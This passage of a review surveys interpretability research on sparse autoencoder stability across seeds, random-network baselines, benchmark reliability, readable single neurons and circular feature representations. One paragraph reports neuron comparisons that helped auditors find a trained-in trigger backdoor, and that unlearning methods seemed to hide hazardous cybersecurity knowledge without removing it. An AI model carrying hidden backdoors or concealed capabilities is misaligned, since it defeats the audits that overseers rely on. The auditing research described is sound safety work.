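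The share of stable latents depends heavily on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rises with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies reported that over 90% of latents in GPT-2 were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted which latents were stable with an AUROC of 0.869, so researchers may be able to identify many unstable latents without training a second autoencoder.

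Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, reported even lower figures for large models. Autoencoders trained on web text from two different seeds shared about 54% of their latents on GPT-2, 22% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 11% on one with 8 billion. These autoencoders were trained on only 100 to 150 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders, so short training may explain part of the difference. The share also varied with the training text. On Pythia 2.8B, it was 29% with text the model had generated and 13% with FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's own training data. But self-generated text was no better than web text in most of the models for which Cho and colleagues compared the two.

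### Random networks and random directions

Latents can get good labels even when a model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. They then gave it texts with some words marked, and it used each label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the latent.

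In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers. The gap was larger in the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that a network with random weights scores above chance because it still gives the same word similar activations each time, and most words are rare, so its activations contain sparse patterns that an autoencoder can find and a language model can describe.

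Heap and colleagues found that latents from trained and random models also differed in how widely their activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, while in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few words. A latent for a single word is therefore weak evidence of anything the model has learned, even if its label is perfect. The code-error latent in Claude is stronger evidence, because it responds to many different errors in several programming languages.

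Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features that varied in frequency. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three still recovered almost none. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

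They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at, or kept near, their random starting values. One version fixed the latents' directions. Another let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or higher. A third fixed the encoder's weights. The rows below come from autoencoders with different designs and numbers of active latents, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

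| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Fixed random directions | Fixed random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The closest matches to full training mostly come from the directions that could move, and these are less random than they sound. A direction made of 0.8 times its starting value plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that second direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit on movement leaves plenty of room for learning. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction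 and at changing facts.

However, fixed random directions were as good as learned ones for detecting a concept with one latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

The WordNet comparison by Olson and colleagues separates learned latents from random directions much more clearly. For each DINOv2 latent, they found the narrowest heading that includes every ImageNet class that activated it, then calculated

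coverage = classes that activate the latent ÷ all classes under the heading.

If a latent responds to four of the five classes under a heading, its coverage is 0.8. Of 491,520 latents, 593 had a coverage above 0.75, compared with six of the same number of random directions. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for these latents, but they make up only about 0.12% of all latents. A latent that responds to a single class also gets the maximum coverage. Random directions are a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, whose encoders could still learn when each latent should be active.

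### Do latents help to detect concepts?

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a few of them should be enough to recognise a concept, especially when there is little training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the latents of a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder whose average activations differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the model's original activations.

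For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. When they added latent probes to the options, these were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. Latent probes also didn't improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were deliberately wrong, latent probes did worse than logistic regression.

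Probes trained on autoencoder latents also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in a different language. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the eight most useful latents on the training data included one labeled "mentions of living rooms" but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent slightly improved performance on the new data. The label helped to identify a misleading signal, but using the autoencoder had not prevented the probe from relying on it.

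The better performance of logistic regression counts against the idea that latents are the natural units for describing what a model represents. On the AxBench steering benchmark, latents chosen by their labels also did worse than a simple difference of means. But the logistic regression results don't prove that latents are artificial, because a probe on the original activations can use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and its direction can be fitted to the task.

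### Are the benchmarks reliable?

Researchers usually compare new autoencoder designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench evaluations by repeating each with different seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing some scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

Two evaluations failed badly as measures of autoencoder quality. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a probe on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are men, then ablate the latents linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents that matter most to one probe and check whether related probes still work. At some settings, scores on both fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.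 Scores on spurious correlation removal were also negatively correlated with true quality when researchers ablated many latents.

Chanin then compared four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Korznikov and colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to feature recovery. On many of the other 27, a different version scored best with each seed. The most reliable evaluation apart from reconstruction was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks. A small improvement on SAEBench may therefore be due to the choice of seed, although larger differences between designs are easier to detect.

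### Stable latents and shared subspaces

Low overlap between dictionaries would matter less if the latents that do not reappear were unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%, and most latents appeared either in nearly all the dictionaries or in almost none.

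The researchers called a latent stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable latents and 32% of labels for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

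Unstable latents might also describe the same part of activation space in different ways. Suppose one seed finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 2/3, so no latent counts as reappearing under the 0.7 rule. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so any point in it can be written as a weighted sum of the directions in either set.

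Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one dictionary occupied a region of activation space that also accounted well for the unstable latents of another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary also worked almost as well on a different one. However, the region had about 60% of the effective dimension of the whole space, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. The classifier is better evidence because it shows that unstable directions differ consistently from stable ones.

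This suggests that, at least for GPT-2, an autoencoder can find many latents that do not depend on its seed, along with others that are somewhat arbitrary. The researchers also built more stable dictionaries from the directions that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as standard dictionaries.

### Do matching latents have matching effects?

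Two latents can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. In that case, ablating one may not have the same effect as ablating the other. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, another vision model. Li paired latents from different seeds by direction, ablated each one separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

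error = total squared difference between the two changes ÷ total squared size of the first change.

A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. If the second ablation changed the output in the same way as the first but only half as much, the error would be 0.25.

Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. In DINOv2, 12% passed at layer 6 and 70% passed at layer 11 with a dictionary half as large. In SigLIP, 41% passed at layer 11. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had fixed random directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained latents. Many latents therefore have effects that survive a change of seed, although most failed the test in two of the three settings. Surviving effects are stronger evidence that a feature belongs to the model than similar directions or labels are.

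Pairs of latents with similar directions often failed the test. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both decoder directions and encoder weights failed. Comparing what the two latents added to the activations at the edited layer predicted the outcome better than comparing their directions and encoder weights. This comparison also accounts for when and how strongly each latent is active.

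Li's experiment also bears on whether unstable latents are different descriptions of a shared space. If they are, a weighted combination of latents from the second dictionary might reproduce the effect of one latent from the first. Li fitted such combinations using every latent in the second dictionary. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs whose directions or encoder weights matched poorly, and at most 11 of the combinations for these pairs passed. Two dictionaries may therefore span the same space but differ in when their latents are active, which would make the effect of ablating a latent depend on the seed. The shared-subspace explanation may still hold for language models, since Li used ReLU autoencoders on vision models, while Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2.

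## Can single neurons be read on their own?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, and some of its latents depend on the random seed. Neurons are the units the model computes with, so reading them requires no second network. In late 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons in modern language models are readable. Researchers have argued about whether neurons are special since 2013.

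### The rotation test

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) presented an early challenge to the idea that single neurons are especially meaningful. They studied networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet. For single neurons and for random directions in the same layer, they collected the held-out images that produced the strongest activation. Both sets of images looked coherent. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction to digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

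Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with Network Dissection, their automatic labeling method, by rotating a layer's activation space. Suppose one neuron responds to lamps and another to dogs, so that a lamp produces the activations (1, 0) and a dog produces (0, 1). Rotating the space by 45 degrees changes these to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the second axis responds equally to both. The layer still contains the same information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation.

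If neurons are special, rotating a layer's axes should reduce the number of concepts the axes match, whereas if most directions matched some concept, rotation would only change which concepts they match. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. The number of different concepts that matched at least one axis fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. For most of the five concepts it compared, the best neuron was a better match than the best axis after rotation.

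The rotation test is stronger evidence than the earlier comparison by Szegedy and colleagues, because it counts matches with concepts that people had marked in advance. The earlier study looked only at the top images and judged them by eye, and people can find a theme in the top examples for almost any direction. The researchers acknowledged that such inspection does not explain how a direction behaves on other inputs.

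However, the rotation test shows only that neurons are better than random directions, and other directions could be better still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components reflected the network's function more completely and were easier for people to understand.

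### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Some neurons in image classifiers appeared to mix unrelated things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) examined neurons in the fully connected layers just before a classifier's output by optimising images to activate them. For some neurons, this produced the same hybrid whatever the starting image, such as a yellow dog combined with a bathtub. For others, it produced more uniform pictures, such as an arch.

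An InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts later became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The usual interpretation, repeated in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is that the neuron happened to acquire unrelated features. The circuit in which a car detector feeds into several dog neurons seemed to show that superposition was the cause, although polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

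Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had people score neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year used a language model to write and test labels for neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its loosest measure.

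### The case that networks are "already clean"

The strongest challenge to this view came in October 2026 from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata, now at Goodfire, presents as a working hypothesis. According to the essay, Cammarata and Chris Olah misread the car circuit, which they found in 2019. Cammarata also helped write *Zoom In*, the article that made the circuit famous.

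Researchers had thought that later neurons could recover the car signal by combining the dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only one of its kind that Cammarata had seen, and according to the essay, no other published example is known. This removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens.

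Better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of the same size on the same data, adding later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, they should have remained, because the new versions had no more neurons than the original.

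Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by storing unrelated features together, as the superposition explanation holds, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. The comparison is a fairly direct test of that explanation in one family of image classifiers. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

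### Positive and negative poles

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. This makes sense because of how recent models compute them. In many models, including Qwen and Llama, an MLP neuron's activation is

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the layer's input, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, the gate's value is about 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if u · x is 2, and −5.7 if u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate's value is only −0.14, and the activation is at most 0.3 in size for the same values of u · x. A strong activation of either sign therefore usually needs an open gate, and the two signs can occur on quite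 different inputs.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

This figure is much higher than the 1.7% in 2023, but the models are newer, the tools are better, and the criterion for success has changed. Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure. A neuron that responds to legal terms when positive and to cooking when negative would count as two clean poles, although a label for the whole neuron would have to mention both.

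### What counts as one concept?

Many neurons that look polysemantic may have developed through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and gradually extends to related ones during training. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the letters and the phrase were unrelated.

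Recursive generalization differs from superposition in how a neuron's features relate to each other. If a network combines features only because they rarely occur together, you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other features from knowing one of them. After recursive generalization, each new pattern is related to an earlier one. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least readable neurons during training, and found that they too had come to respond to related subjects.

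A chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. For example, "do it yourself" could lead to home repairs, then hammers, then auctions. A researcher who looks for a connection after seeing the examples will usually find one, so the patterns a neuron responds to after training are weak evidence for recursive generalization. Tracking the order in which the neuron acquires those patterns gives much better evidence, because it shows whether the supposed intermediate steps came first.

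*NeuronScope* (2026) takes the more traditional view that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns. It argues that a single description of such a neuron is too vague to capture the specific patterns. Both accounts could describe the same neuron. One researcher might treat "do-it-yourself and related text" as one job, while another might divide it into three patterns. Either description is useful only if it predicts when the neuron will be active.

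The 90% figure also depends on how far down the range of activations an auditor looks. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens. Its 20 strongest activations, from 8 to 10, are all on text about the Titanic, and the next 180, from 3 to 8, are on text about other voyages. An auditor who looks only at activations above 80% of the maximum finds only the Titanic, while one who looks at the top 20% of active tokens finds that nine in ten are about other voyages.

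Cammarata gives the example of a real neuron for the Titanic. It activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the labeling tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. Cammarata warns against treating any of these percentages as precise.

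### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues had already tested a different part of the case for neurons, in work first released in November 2025. Researchers often chose latents over neurons because a few latents seemed enough to explain a behaviour, while explaining it with neurons took far more units. Arora and colleagues argued that much of this difference arose because earlier studies had compared latents with the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of with the neurons themselves. Each of those coordinates mixes the outputs of many neurons.

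Their main test used sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". They ranked neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They then kept the top neurons as the circuit, set every other neuron to its average activation, and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − baseline) / (full model's preference − baseline),

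where preference means how much more highly the model scores the correct verb than the incorrect one, and the baseline is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit alone gives 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging only the circuit's neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

With an improved method of estimating influence, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which is similar to the number of autoencoder latents needed. Using neurons also avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction error, part of which has to be included in the circuit as an unexplained remainder.

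A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, so Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons do. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups, including neurons for Texas, for capitals and for answering "Austin". Some descriptions were only loosely related to their group. One "Dallas" neuron responded mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron was described as responding to words ending in "un".

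When the researchers multiplied a group's activations by a fixed factor, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led to the capitals of other states. One neuron's description was about the word "is" in text on state capitals. Lowering or raising its activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions. This shows that some individual neurons have understandable effects. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions, and these neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit. They acknowledge that full circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

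### Do weak activations matter?

Labels fit strong activations best, for both neurons and latents. This may not be a serious problem if the model hardly uses weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

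For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

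Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but that the important modes are few enough to describe.

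They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each one. A separate model used these descriptions in three tests:

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron is active in a passage, compared with random text | 95% correct |
| Predict strong activations token by token and use them in place of the real ones | Restored 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron |
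| Write new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text will usually have nothing to do with a neuron's subject. The description "American states" might be enough to distinguish a passage that activates a Colorado neuron from random text. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% figure is better evidence because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use, but it covers only strong activations. The third test shows only that the description includes something the neuron responds to, and the description may leave out other things.

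A critic on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026), soon tested whether the result about weak activations holds for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense models, which use all their MLP neurons for every token. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

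In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
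| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results count against the idea that a model's computation becomes easier to follow as it grows, because a complete account of one token would have to cover more neurons in a larger model. They don't show that any particular neuron is hard to label, and they are compatible with Cammarata's suggestion that neurons become more specialised in larger networks. They also suggest that the 7.8% of neurons Goodfire kept is an unusually low share.

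Part of the reason is how Goodfire counted. Its model also has a shared expert that is active on every token, which the researchers left untouched. With this expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that they kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of keeping a fixed number in each layer's chosen experts, would lower the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will activate most strongly on numbers, whatever its weights. To test this, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from how the tokens were sorted. The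 test has not yet covered Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so this explanation may not apply there.

A small average rise in loss can also hide large effects on unusual text. If all tokens start with the same loss, a 58% rise on 5% of them and no change on the rest raises the average by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability matters most on unusual text, because researchers want to predict behaviour they haven't already seen, and suggests testing the neuron descriptions on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, nonsense, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. This objection is worth taking seriously because, in the BERT illusion, a neuron's apparent theme changed with the collection of text.

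### Inputs and outputs

Most attempts to label a neuron start with the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what it contributes to the model's output. An MLP neuron has a fixed output vector w, and adds

activation × w

to the residual stream. However varied its inputs are, it can therefore only add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it when the activation is negative.

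One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the answer "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it cover both computer security and the Bible, but it has one simple effect on the output, which its automatic description does not mention. By contrast, the two dictionary entries for "green" were active on similar inputs but had different effects.

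Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a vector makes more likely later in the model. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, or neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs.

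The claim also depends on the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the text positions averaged in the original lens contribute very noisy data. It also reported that a version that mostly discards them is more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A list of likely words may also miss how a neuron affects other neurons, especially in early layers, where most readings from the lens are hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, so they did not rely on the lens alone.

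A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers, which addresses a second objection, that the same concept might have a different representation in each layer. A third objection is that facts are spread over too many neurons to read. Making a model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed across neurons and still be readable.

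Whether to label a neuron by its inputs or its output depends on the label's purpose. Predicting when a neuron will be active requires knowing its inputs. The label "adds John" describes an output, so it would be little help in predicting that the neuron responds to a password-cracking program. Knowing the output is necessary for changing the model's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues used both, grouping activations by the earlier neurons that cause them and the later ones that use them.

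### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If a neuron's inputs and output both have clear labels, it should work as a ready-made detector and steering vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models. They chose neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, based on the passages that activated the neurons most strongly, their automatic descriptions and the words their output vectors made more likely. This requires no labeled examples or training.

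The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Autoencoder latents did worse when Wu and colleagues chose them by label in AxBench, although the two studies used different tests. One likely reason the neurons did better is that Shone and Dunlap considered what each neuron adds to the model as well as what activates it.

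Neurons also make it easy to compare two versions of a model, because further training changes the weights but leaves each neuron in place. Autoencoders trained separately on the two versions might find different latents even where the model had not changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after training that gave models a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that activates only on a certain trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

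A much broader experiment shows how easily a single neuron's vector can produce a striking effect. The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports a test of all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. The model was asked "Who are you?" twice for each neuron, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (about 4%), including one that said "I am a smallpox virus," the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI.

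This evidence is too weak to justify labeling that neuron "smallpox virus". The added vectors were between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector, far more than one of the 12,288 neurons in its layer would normally contribute. The experiment also used only one prompt, and under strong changes about a third of replies differed when the researchers only ran the prompts in different batches. The clearest cases were more stable. Of 580 that the researchers repeated in three batch arrangements, 536 gave the same persona each time.

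## Are features straight lines or more complex shapes?

Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoder latents and single neurons each represent a feature as one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features this way. Researchers have since found features that take up more than one dimension, such as the day of the week and the number of characters in a line of text. These count against some versions of the hypothesis but not others.

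### Versions of the hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. A single well-established exception refutes the strong form, but the weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any exception wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues add that confirming the weak form for one feature in one model provides little evidence about other features or other models. For example, finding a direction for gender in one model tells us little about verb tense, or about gender in the next model.

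Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things that researchers mean by a linear representation:

- **Subspace:** the steps from "king" to "queen", from "man" to "woman" and between other such pairs all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

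They proved that these are connected in the last step of a language model, where the score for each word is the dot product of the model's state h with that word's output vector u. If the step from "king" to "queen" is a multiple a of a shared direction g, then

ln(probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = a × (h · g).

The dot product of an activation with g therefore determines the odds of the female word against the male one. Changing the concept requires adding a second vector to the activation. This vector must have a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the directions for concepts that vary independently of gender, such as language. The proofs cover only the last layer, but researchers do most probing and steering in the middle layers.

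### The days of the week

A circle can represent the days of the week with Sunday next to Monday, whereas seven evenly spaced points on a line would put those two days furthest apart. If Monday is day 0, day k is at the angle 2πk/7 and has coordinates (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

| Day | Angle | Coordinates | Reading along Tuesday's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) | 1 |
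| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.22 |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.22 |

Each day is now the same distance from the next, and moving m days ahead means turning by 2πm/7. This takes two dimensions, because the value along any single direction rises for part of the week and falls for the rest. Along the first axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62.

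Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles without specifying any concept in advance. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. They found circles for days of the week and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

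A two-dimensional shape might just be a combination of two ordinary features. To test this, Engels and colleagues measured whether some rotation could split each shape into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for how hard they were to split this way. The researchers could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable shapes.

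The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

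This refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. But a circle lies in a plane, and Engels and colleagues accept that the features they found are linear in the looser sense that each occupies a low-dimensional subspace of activation space.

### Does the model move around the circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not turn halfway round a circle of months, which would also give the right answer. At the last token of the question, the answer starts to emerge at layer 18, but a circle of months becomes reliably detectable there only between layers 22 and 25.

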